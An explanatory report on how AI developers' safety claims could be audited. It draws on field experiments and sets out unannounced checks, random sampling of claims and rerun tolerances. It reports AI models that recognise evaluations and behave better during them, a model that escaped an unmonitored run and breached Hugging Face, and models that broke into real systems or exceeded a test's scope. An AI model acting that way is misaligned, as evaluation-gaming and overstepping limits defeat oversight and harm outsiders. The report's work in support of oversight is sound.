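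More frequent visits may have helped sellers learn what to expect from them. Weekly visits reduced sales by 16 percentage points, but visits twice a week reduced them by only seven. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), and Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's own model predicts that frequent visits work better in the long run. Auditing AI developers less often because of this result would be a mistake. A more modest lesson is that auditors should vary their methods, so that a company can't prepare for the next audit by studying the last one.

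### When does secrecy deter more than an announcement?

Inspectors can keep secret what they will examine as well as when they will come. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses speeding to explain when this helps. Suppose the police can watch two of ten stretches of road, and the fine for speeding is $100. If drivers don't know which two, speeding on any stretch carries a 20% chance of a fine, or an expected loss of $20. If the police announce the two stretches, the expected loss rises to $100 there and falls to zero on the other eight.

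| Value of speeding to the driver, per stretch | Secret patrols | Announced patrols |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | The driver obeys the limit on all ten stretches | The driver obeys on two |
| $30 | The driver speeds on all ten stretches | The driver obeys on two |

Secrecy is better when a small risk is enough to deter people, and an announcement is better when it isn't. Lazear applies the same reasoning to schools. Students who find learning hard should know exactly what a test will cover, or they might decide that studying isn't worth the effort. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) also shows that police who want to minimize crime may do best with occasional bursts of intense surveillance. Both arguments are theoretical.

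Lazear's argument implies that auditors should not always keep secret which of a developer's claims they will check. Take the earlier example of a developer with 200 safety claims, 20 of which the auditor can check. Suppose a check always exposes a false claim and the fine is $1 million. If the choice of claims is secret, a false claim has a 10% chance of being caught, so the expected fine is $100,000. If a false claim is worth $50,000 to the company, secrecy deters false claims among all 200, while an announcement deters them only among the 20 to be checked. If a false claim is worth $500,000, secrecy no longer deters any, but an announcement still deters them among those 20. Above $1 million, neither approach deters false claims, and the penalty has to be larger.

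A regulator can combine announced and secret checks by announcing that auditors will always check the few claims on which a developer could gain most by cheating, and keeping secret which other claims they will check. The fines in American state laws are so low that many important claims probably belong in the group that is always checked.

Inspectors can announce that inspections will take place without revealing where. In simulations by Banerjee and colleagues, the best crackdown reduced drunk driving by 67% if drivers had to discover it for themselves, and by 72% if the police announced that it had begun. Letters warning taxpayers about audits also raised compliance modestly. Developers should therefore know that unannounced checks happen, but not when.

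### What happens between releases

Much of the scrutiny of AI developers, including safety reports and the US government's voluntary tests, happens around the time of a release. Developers set their own release dates, so they know well in advance when their records must be ready.

Between releases, the company trains new models, experiments with them and may use them internally. OpenAI didn't intend to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so an audit tied to that model's release would never have happened.

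The road and fish-market experiments suggest that developers would take more care when they expect an auditor. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a team that is short of time will first finish the work someone is about to inspect. Banerjee and colleagues argue that moving checks around works best when offenders learn quickly and have an attractive alternative to the place being watched. Both conditions apply to a developer, which knows the audit schedule from the start and can get much of a model's value by using it internally before release.

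Fish sellers and drunk drivers leave little evidence behind, but a developer's computer logs can last for years. An auditor who arrives in October can check what happened in August if the company has kept the records, so for past decisions, a duty to keep records probably matters more than surprise. The case for unannounced checks is fairly strong for things that staff can change in an afternoon, such as who can copy a model's weights, whether the monitoring software is running, or whether the safeguards on a model are still the ones the auditor tested.

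### Combining the three kinds of audit

Auditors should spend most of their time on a few decisions that could do great harm, and should check every one. These include the first internal use of a much more capable model, its release, and the removal of an important safeguard. Drivers could avoid a fixed checkpoint only because there was another road, but a developer would have to wait for the auditor's report before going ahead, so it couldn't avoid these audits even though it could predict them.

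Unannounced checks would cover the time in between. Banerjee and colleagues' simulations suggest that even a few can matter. Once drivers know the police's habits, the best plan puts 90% of checkpoints on the most popular road and 10% on the others, because drivers would otherwise move to roads they knew were clear. However, the drivers in the model fear checkpoints so much that a slight risk of meeting one keeps them sober. A developer facing a $1 million fine has much less to fear, so unannounced checks should probably take up more than a tenth of the auditors' time.

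The dates need some thought. If the auditor makes one surprise visit per quarter, a company that gets its visit in the first week knows it is safe for the next twelve. A better method is to draw lots every week, with the same chance each time. If that chance is 8%, a developer will get about four visits a year, and a visit this week reveals nothing about next week. A safeguard that is off for six weeks has a

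*1 − 0.92⁶ ≈ 39%*

chance of coinciding with at least one visit. With quarterly visits on known dates, the company could switch the safeguard off after one visit and restore it before the next.

During a visit, the auditor could pick a model from the developer's inventory, test whether its safeguards match the company's description, and read the logs from a randomly chosen week. Irregular visits make auditors' work harder to plan, and in Chile they cost more than regular ones because inspectors had to be on call for longer. Sharing one team among six developers would help, since about 25 visits a year across the six are easier to staff than four at one company.

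The regulator should also keep some auditors free to respond to problems. A serious incident, an employee's complaint or a contradiction between public documents, like those the Midas Project found, could prompt an extra audit. When Levine testified in 2012, about half of American workplace inspections were responses to complaints or accidents. But if every incident report led to a full investigation of the company, developers would have another reason not to report incidents. An audit that follows a prompt and honest report should cover only that incident and its causes, while a concealed incident should lead to a much wider audit.

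A hypothetical regulator with 20 weeks of auditors' time per developer might spend ten on the major decisions, six on unannounced visits and four on incidents and complaints. None of the experiments tested such a combination, so the regulator should adjust this split as it learns which audits find the most serious faults.

### Costs and arbitrary targeting

The Californian inspections did no detectable harm to business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. Sales were almost the same in both groups, although the margin of error includes a loss of about 8%. These results may not carry over to AI companies, because the firms in Levine's study had an average of 34 employees and a safety inspection rarely delays a product launch.

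Delay would be the biggest drawback of an AI audit that has to finish before a release. A fixed time limit would help, but if a model could go on sale automatically once the time ran out, the developer would benefit from handing over its records slowly. The countdown should therefore start only when the auditor has everything it asked for. An auditor that then needs more than, say, three weeks should have to justify the extension to the regulator. Unannounced checks should disrupt developers much less, because auditors can read logs and test a copy of a model without stopping a training run.

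Developers may also fear that officials will use audits to punish a company that has criticized the government, or will go easy on one with friends in office. Choosing everything by lottery would remove this risk, but the Gujarat simulations suggest it would also make inspections much less effective. A reasonable compromise is to let auditors choose most of what they examine, while a lottery decides how often and when they make unannounced visits. The regulator could draw the year's dates in advance and leave them in a sealed file with a court, so that anyone could open the file at the end of the year and confirm that the visits followed the draw.

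Audits prompted by complaints leave the most room for abuse, since a competitor could complain just to keep a rival's staff busy. The law should list the events that justify an extra audit and require a complaint to identify a specific claim the developer made and some evidence against it. The regulator should also publish how many audits each developer received and why. A developer that thinks it was treated unfairly should be able to appeal, but only after the visit, because an appeal beforehand would give it time to prepare.

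## What do audited organisations change, and what do they leave alone?

A company may not know when an unannounced audit will happen, but after one audit its staff know what auditors check. They then have a reason to put their effort there and neglect the rest. In Indonesia, for example, teams that expected an audit stole less from their road projects but gave more of the jobs to officials' relatives.

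The most detailed evidence on how this happens comes from two studies, one of public purchasing in Chile and one of air pollution in the United States. Both are natural experiments based on administrative rules rather than lotteries.

### Audits that discouraged auctions

Public bodies in Chile, such as hospitals and ministries, do most of their buying through auctions. Any qualified firm can bid, and the buyer has to publish its criteria in advance. A buyer can also choose a supplier directly, usually after getting a single quote, if it gives one of 21 permitted reasons. The government was promoting auctions because they are more open and competitive, and its auditors assumed audits would help.

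*Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found that audits had the opposite effect. In 2011 and 2012, Chile's national comptroller gave each public body a score for its importance. Among bodies of medium risk, those scoring just above certain cutoffs were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited than those just below. The bodies didn't know the score existed, so they couldn't aim for one side of a cutoff.

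Bodies just above the cutoffs later put 7 to 9 percentage points less of their spending through auctions than bodies just below, and 6 to 8 points more through direct contracts. Buyers justified over half of the extra direct contracts by claiming an emergency, which is hard to check afterwards. More contracts went to small firms, local firms and firms that had sold to the same body before. Prices rose by about 10% to 15% in the small group of products whose prices could be compared. Many bodies above the cutoffs weren't audited and some below them were, so the effect of an audit itself must be larger than these gaps, but the study can't measure it precisely.

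The researchers wanted to find out why buyers had turned away from auctions, so they persuaded the comptroller to record every check in further audits of 105 contracts.

| | Auction | Direct contract |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per contract | 51 | 19 |
| Faults found per contract | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Faults per check | About 9% | About 9% |
| Contracts that led to a formal investigation | 24% | 12% |

Auditors found a fault in roughly one check in eleven under either purchasing method, so buyers were apparently no more careless with auctions. But an auction has more steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake that an auditor can find. The gap in the number of checks between the two methods was almost the same for purchases of similar size and type.

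Formal punishment was uncommon, but buyers feared reprimands and damage to their careers. In a later survey of 213 purchasing officers, 73% said the consequences of such faults were at least as bad as losing 5% of their income for a year. The survey gave little support to other explanations. Only about 4% of officers thought that a body was safer from auditors in the year after an audit. The typical officer spent five hours on an audit, so audits are unlikely to have left officers too busy to organise auctions.

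### Why a detailed framework attracts more findings

An auditor who checks a developer's safety framework line by line will find more faults in a detailed one. At Chile's rate of one fault in eleven checks, a framework with 60 specific duties would produce five or six findings and one with 15 would produce one or two, even if both companies were equally careful. A regulator that ranks companies by their number of breaches will teach them to promise less. Regulators should instead publish findings as a share of the checks they made, and give more weight to serious findings.

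Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance shows how a company can react to such findings. The review found several shortfalls in how Anthropic had followed the first version of its framework, which Anthropic (2026) lists in the framework's public history. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, so they might have understated what the models could do. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed testing, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

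The longer interval was reasonable, since the three extra days had allowed better tests. But an auditor working from a list of dates would have found the missed deadline and not the weak elicitation, which mattered more for safety. A safety file can contain every required test and still provide little evidence that the tests were good or that the safeguards work.

Gerardino and colleagues suggest checking the same number of steps under each purchasing method, or looking harder at the reasons buyers give for avoiding an auction. The comptroller responded to the study by auditing more direct contracts.

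AI developers also give reasons why a new model doesn't have to meet a safety limit or be evaluated again. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives two examples collected by the Midas Project. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026, Google released a much stronger version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode and said that its evaluations of an earlier model covered it. Google later said that it had run further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

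Gallagher is a critic of the companies, and either reason might prove sound if examined. But an auditor who checks only the tests that took place won't examine them. Auditors should therefore ask each developer for a list of the tests it skipped and the limits it decided not to apply, and examine the most important reasons first. The Chilean evidence supports this fairly well, because buyers there relied most on the excuse that was hardest to check.

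### Cleaner air every sixth day

Many American pollution monitors measure fine dust only once every six days, because this costs about half as much as measuring it daily. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to study pollution on the other five days.

The air around monitors that ran every sixth day contained 1.6% less particulate pollution on monitored days than on other days. Hardly anything else in nature or business follows a six-day cycle. The gap disappeared when a monitor closed, and it did not appear around sites that measured pollution every day.

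The average gap was small, but it rose to over 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and fell almost to zero when the same county had recently had clean air. Counties that exceed the limit face costly penalties, and local governments seem to have helped avoid them. They were 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask people to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running.

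Pollution seems to have fallen on monitored days, which were one in six, without rising on the others. The schedule therefore did some good, but it also made official readings understate the pollution people usually breathed.

Some local agencies may even have turned off air monitors when they expected pollution. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether more than 1,300 monitors tended to be off on days when the local government expected bad air, and found clusters that fit this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Most agencies didn't appear to do this, but the result is a good reason to treat missing records as a finding in their own right.

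For AI, Zou's results suggest looking hardest at what happens outside the tests when a model is close to a capability threshold. A developer whose model is far from any threshold has little to gain from behaving differently when watched.

### Models that no auditor sees

The biggest gap in the scrutiny of AI developers has been their internal use of models before release. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that external assessments still largely excluded this use and focused on particular capabilities and safeguards.

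The attack on Hugging Face showed that a company's own checks can have the same gap. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had been monitoring its internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the greatest risk, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It was not monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

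OpenAI put its effort where it expected trouble, but it misjudged where trouble would occur. Nothing in this account suggests that it left the run unmonitored to avoid scrutiny. Even so, an auditor who tested the monitoring only where it was running could have found no faults. The auditor's first job is therefore to compare the list of monitored runs with the list of all runs.

Cost gives companies a reason to limit what they change. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. The company now requires the system for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. A developer in a hurry could save a lot of computing power by monitoring only the runs that an outsider will ask about.

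Outside scrutiny is starting to cover more of what AI companies do internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, began assessing its model alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company in November 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers unreleased models. Both companies did this voluntarily, so they could narrow the scope again.

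### When the product recognises the test

In the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, the company had installed software in diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run the pollution controls fully only during them. Inspectors could repeat the laboratory test and get the same clean result each time. The deception came to light after researchers measured the exhaust on the road.

AI models can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one example of each kind, it would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison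 group scored 0.92. Much more capable models have come out since.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model recognised many alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well after doing so. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the recognition themselves. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

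Models can also mistake reality for a test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models breached real systems during evaluations. The company later concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

A developer can report such tests with complete honesty and still give a false picture. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, recognises 60% of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. The tests will then show a rate of

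*(1 − 0.6) × 10% = 4%*

If the developer ran ten times as many tests, it would get a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The back-checks that exposed false readings in Gujarat wouldn't help much either, because a second team repeating the same tests would also get about 4%.

Measurements taken in ordinary conditions exposed the gap in the American air and German car cases. The closest equivalent for AI is a record of what a model does in everyday use inside the company, which an auditor could compare with the test results. Developers should also publish how often a model appeared to recognise a test, although a model may recognise one without showing it.

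The problem is probably worse for tests of how a model tends to behave than for tests of what it can do. In a test of ability, a model that recognises the test scores lower only if it holds back. Anthropic argues in its risk report that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but lists the possibility that this is wrong as another limitation.

### Rewriting the promise

The Chilean buyers could choose between two procedures, but they couldn't change the purchasing law. An AI developer can change its own safety framework, so if a commitment becomes inconvenient, the developer may be able to revise it instead of breaking it.

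Anthropic published nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Many of the changes clarified the wording, and some added duties. One change in May 2025 excluded all sophisticated insiders, not only those working for a foreign state, from the attackers that a security standard had to stop. Anthropic called this a minor revision and made it in the same month that it first applied the safeguards at that level.

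The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that political attention had moved to competitiveness. It also said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels alone. Anthropic said it could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy. It chose instead to set goals that are "nonbinding but publicly-declared", to publish regular risk reports, and to submit some of them to outside review.

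Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher quotes a different argument from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and said the old rule had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can distort the measurement that is supposed to trigger it.

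OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, just after it had found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It said that growing risks during internal development and testing called for a broader approach. OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and tightened its security, so the rewrite may not have been as convenient as its timing might suggest. An auditor has to compare each duty in the old and new versions, because a revision can strengthen a framework as well as weaken it.

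Companies can also choose which promises the law will enforce. Anthropic wrote a separate, shorter document to comply with California's SB 53, and OpenAI also has a separate framework for legal purposes. Gallagher objects that Anthropic's document defines risk tiers without tying binding safeguards to them, and that a company could easily pass an audit against it.

Developers need to revise their frameworks, since nobody could have written good rules in 2023 for the models of 2026. A regulator could allow revisions and still make it harder to drop a commitment at the last minute. It could judge each model against the framework in force when the model's final training began, unless the new version is stricter. The auditor could also publish a list of the duties that each revision removed or weakened. No experiment has tested either measure.

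### Should auditors check procedures or outcomes?

An auditor can check whether a company took the steps it promised, or test whether its safeguards work. Gomez and colleagues compare different kinds of audit. Testing a model gives the most direct evidence about its dangers, but it requires scarce specialists and can delay a release. The results also go out of date quickly as models and methods of attack change. Audits of how a company makes decisions require fewer resources and stay valid for longer. Audits of systems such as access controls and monitoring fall in between.

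The better choice depends on what the auditor wants to know.

| Question | What to examine | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Do the filters block dangerous requests? | Outcome | Failures are frequent enough to count |
| Does the monitoring catch an agent that exceeds its permissions? | Outcome, in a simulated incident | A written alarm procedure doesn't show that the alarm works |
| Did the safety team review the model before its release? | Procedure | Dated records can settle it |
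| Did the company monitor every run it should have? | Procedure | An auditor can compare two lists |
| Could the model help someone cause mass deaths? | Both | Tests may be inconclusive, and nobody can wait for the real outcome |

Testing outcomes works best when failures are common enough to measure and the test resembles real use. Neither is true when testing for biological weapons risk. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. When tests can't settle the question, an auditor has to rely more on whether the company tried hard enough to find out and took precautions while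 it was unsure.

Procedural checks are also cheap, and a missing record is much easier to prove than an inadequate safeguard. They can point to real losses too. In Indonesia, the auditors' marks for administration were a better guide to the missing money than their marks for the road itself.

That correlation is a good reason to read the files, but it may not last among AI developers. The Indonesian villages were seldom audited, so few officials could have learned how to satisfy the auditors. A developer that is audited every year will learn fast, and its good records may then reflect only its skill at paperwork. Auditors can guard against this by using faults in the records to decide which safeguards to test first, and by also testing a few whose records look perfect.

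## How can self-reported evaluation results be checked by sampling?

An auditor could draw some of the claims in an AI developer's safety report by lottery, as in the Gujarat back-checks, then inspect the records or rerun the tests behind them. A lottery is a fair way to choose a few claims to test among those whose records look perfect.

Random checks are good at exposing a developer that misreports often. If 10 of a report's 200 claims are false, an auditor who checks 20 at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one claim is false, the chance is 10%. Auditors should therefore check every claim that a release depends on and randomly sample the rest.

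### From a safety report to a list of claims

The procedure has six steps:

1. The auditor lists every claim in the report that a record or a rerun could contradict, and adds any result that the developer promised to publish but left out.
2. The auditor and the developer sign the list. From then on, the developer must keep the model versions, logs and test code behind every claim on it.
3. A lottery picks the claims to check, using random numbers that neither side controls, such as the next national lottery draw.
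4. The auditor inspects the original records for each chosen claim, or reruns the test.
5. The auditor compares the result with the claim, using a rule that both sides wrote down before the draw.
6. The auditor publishes how many claims it checked, and how many were right, wrong or impossible to settle.

The list of claims should be final before the developer learns which ones were drawn, because otherwise it could reword or withdraw an awkward claim. If a claim can't be checked because the developer has deleted the model version or the logs, the auditor should count it as a failed check. If the auditor drew a replacement instead, a developer could protect a false claim by deleting the evidence.

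It may be hard to find enough claims to put on the list. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has numbered claims, but a typical one is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and rerunning an evaluation can't prove or disprove that something is unlikely. The argument for such a claim still depends on facts that can go on the list, such as which models the company tested, how they scored and which of their activities it monitored. Sampling would then test the company's evidence, but experts would still have to argue about the conclusion.

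A random sample also can't include anything missing from the list it is drawn from. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering records for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, which no random sample of the original 141,000 could have revealed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

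The same problem can affect claims about safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the gap in filtering lasted 11 months and that Anthropic downgraded its own February verdict after discovering it. An auditor who had tested the filters only on the public product could have found them working. The auditor's inventory of models should therefore also show who uses each one.

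### What can 20 checks find?

Suppose 10 of the 200 claims are false and the auditor draws 20. The first false claim escapes the draw with a probability of 180/200. If it does, the second escapes with a probability of 179/199, and so on. The chance that all ten escape is

*(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34*

which leaves a 66% chance of drawing at least one. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers.

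| False claims among 200 | Chance that 20 checks include at least one | Chance that 50 checks include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 41% | 77% |
| 10 | 66% | 95% |
| 20 | 89% | More than 99% |

These figures assume that checking a false claim always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of ten false claims falls from 66% to about 40% with 20 checks, and from 95% to about 74% with 50. Better access for auditors can therefore improve detection as much as a larger sample can.

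A report can contain false claims even if a sample of it turns up none. If all 20 checks confirm the developer's claims, the report could still contain 26 false ones, because a random draw of 20 would miss all 26 about 5% of the time. After 50 clean checks, the equivalent number is 10. An auditor should publish this upper limit next to the error rate.

Sampling is a poor way to find a single important lie. To have a 95% chance of drawing one particular claim out of 200, the auditor would need to check 190 of them. A company that lies only about the one test that would have delayed its release is therefore unlikely to be caught by a small random sample. In every audit, the auditor needs to check the claims that decide a release, including the result that put the model below a capability threshold, the statement that the tested model is the one on sale, and the statement that the promised safeguards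 are running.

Checking the most important claims every time leaves less time for random checks. If an auditor can check 20 of 200 claims and spends 16 checks on the most important ones, only four are left for the other 184. If ten of those 184 are false, four random checks have about a 20% chance of finding any. With 50 checks, the auditor could check the same 16 and 34 others at random, raising the chance to 88%. Fifty may be realistic because many of the checks are quick. For example, comparing a test's date with a release date takes far less work than rerunning a biology evaluation.

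If the auditor checks a larger share of the claims that are easy to check than of those that are hard to check, the error rate needs a correction. Say a report contains 100 claims about records and 100 test results. The auditor checks 40 of the claims about records and finds one false, then reruns ten of the tests and finds three false results. At those rates, 2.5 of the 100 claims about records and 30 of the 100 test results would be false. The best estimate for the whole report is therefore 32.5 false claims out of 200, or about 16%, compared with the 8% given by dividing all four errors by all 50 checks.

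### When a rerun gives a different score

An auditor who repeats a test will rarely get exactly the same score, even if everybody is honest. Suppose a developer reports that its monitoring caught an AI agent's forbidden actions in 70% of test tasks, and the auditor's rerun gives 60%. If both runs measure the same true rate, the best estimate of it is 65%. The standard error, roughly the size of the gap that chance alone tends to produce, is then

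*√(0.65 × 0.35 × (1/n + 1/n))*

where *n* is the number of tasks in each run. With 100 independent tasks, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points. Chance keeps the gap within about twice that, or 13 points, 95% of the time, so a gap of 10 points is within the noise. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error is 2.1 points and the 95% range is about four points either way. A 10-point gap would then occur by chance less than once in 100,000 reruns.

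Independence matters because 1,000 tasks that are really 100 tasks in ten slightly different wordings may give the auditor little more information than the original 100 would. If both runs use the same tasks, however, neither can get an easier set by luck, so the auditor can compare the runs task by task and allow a smaller gap.

The more results an auditor reruns, the greater the chance of a false alarm. A 95% rule wrongly flags one honest result in 20, so an auditor who reruns 20 honest tests has a 64% chance of accusing the developer at least once. Allowing three standard errors instead of two reduces that chance to about 5%, but it widens the permitted gap to 20 points for a 100-task test, and a developer could then exaggerate by ten points and nearly always pass. With 1,000 tasks the permitted gap would be only about six points, so regulators that want checkable results should require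 large tests.

A gap between reported and retested scores can be too large for chance and still have an innocent cause. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. The research group Epoch AI tested the version released in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have given the model better tools or more computing time, or used a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one in the announcement. Any of these differences could change a score by much more than chance would, without anyone having made up a result.

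The auditor should rerun an important test in two ways. The first rerun copies the developer's prompts, tools, model version and number of attempts, and shows whether the reported score is accurate. In the second, the auditor tries as hard as possible to get a high score, which shows whether the developer's test understated what the model can do. If the developer made little effort to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, the first rerun would match the reported score and the second would exceed it. Neither rerun fully solves the problem of models that recognise tests and behave differently in them.

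### Publishing only the best result

A developer can also mislead readers with genuine scores by running a test several times and publishing only the run it prefers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The site had let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among those that benefited most. In simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On this kind of scale, a model should win about 64% of votes against one rated 100 points lower.

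The researchers entered several private versions of their own on the real site and confirmed that entering more versions could raise a company's ranking, even if the models were identical. The site was independent of the companies, yet its rankings could still be skewed, so an outside score is not automatically fair. Someone also has to count how many versions each company enters.

The same thing can happen with safety tests. Suppose a safeguard stops 60% of attacks, and the developer tests it ten times, with 100 new attacks each time. The best of the ten results will be about 67% or 68% on average. If the developer publishes only that result, an auditor's rerun will typically give about 60%. The difference is well within the 13-point tolerance, so the auditor would have no reason to object to the published result on its own.

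Auditors can detect selective reporting by comparing many results with their reruns. Honest errors should fall in both directions, so about half of reruns should turn out worse than the developer reported. If the developer always publishes the best of ten runs, about nine in ten reruns will turn out worse. An honest developer would have 18 or more of 20 reruns turn out worse in only about one in 5,000 audits. Auditors should therefore publish the direction of every gap, including those within the tolerance.

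A company can also leave a result out or publish it late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report for it until weeks later. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI promised risk tiers in 2026 and then omitted them. A sample drawn only from published claims would miss both, so the auditor has to add promised results to the list.

Reporting standards make results easier to check because they define what a complete report contains. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, with examples of good reporting. They wanted outsiders to be able to judge how rigorous an evaluation was, and many reports gave too little information for that. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) then compared three reports that developers had published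 before the standard existed against it. A developer could satisfy every criterion and still report a false score, but if the report states the number of attempts, for example, an auditor can compare that figure with the logs.

### What outside reviewers have disputed

METR has come closest to checking a developer's claims one by one. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold for concern.

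That statement was wrong. Five of the 16 had initially given answers that suggested a higher risk, and Anthropic had asked them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR said an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. The error was small, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it, but nobody could have found it from the published survey result alone.

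METR's more serious objections were about what the survey could prove. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so someone who thought the risk was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero. The survey's title and wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. METR assessed five of the report's main claims and agreed with four, but found significant problems in the reasoning behind three. METR (2026) accepted the overall conclusion largely because of outside evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed with it on Anthropic's evidence alone.

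A sampling check would have caught the miscounted answer if it had been in the random sample, but it would not have caught the flawed survey question, so auditors need to judge the quality of the evidence separately from its accuracy. METR picked the claims it considered most important. That was sensible for reviewing the argument, but it doesn't provide an error rate for the rest of the report.

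The next dispute was over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In its public August report, the company wrote that AI had sped it up considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a less confident private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two and it seemed plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private version's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

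A pass-or-fail rule wouldn't work for a claim like "less than two", which was consistent with 1.97 but gave readers the wrong impression. METR's own estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 was about 1.9, and it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions. For estimates this uncertain, the auditor should check whether the public version gives the same range and doubts as the private one.

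Reviewers have had very different amounts of information:

- For the November review, METR saw scores of unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed researchers. It did not ask to test the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic didn't offer.
- For a review of another part of the same August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report.
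- Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary.

Random sampling would work well for those 212 scores. METR could have drawn 20 at random and rerun them, although it would have needed more than ten days for the slower ones. No reviewer is known to have published an error rate from a random sample of a developer's results.

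Government institutes can add tests that the developer did not design. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a simulated network to break into and left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%. If the model had misbehaved in only 2% of runs, there would have been about a 42% chance of finding no misbehaviour in 43 runs.

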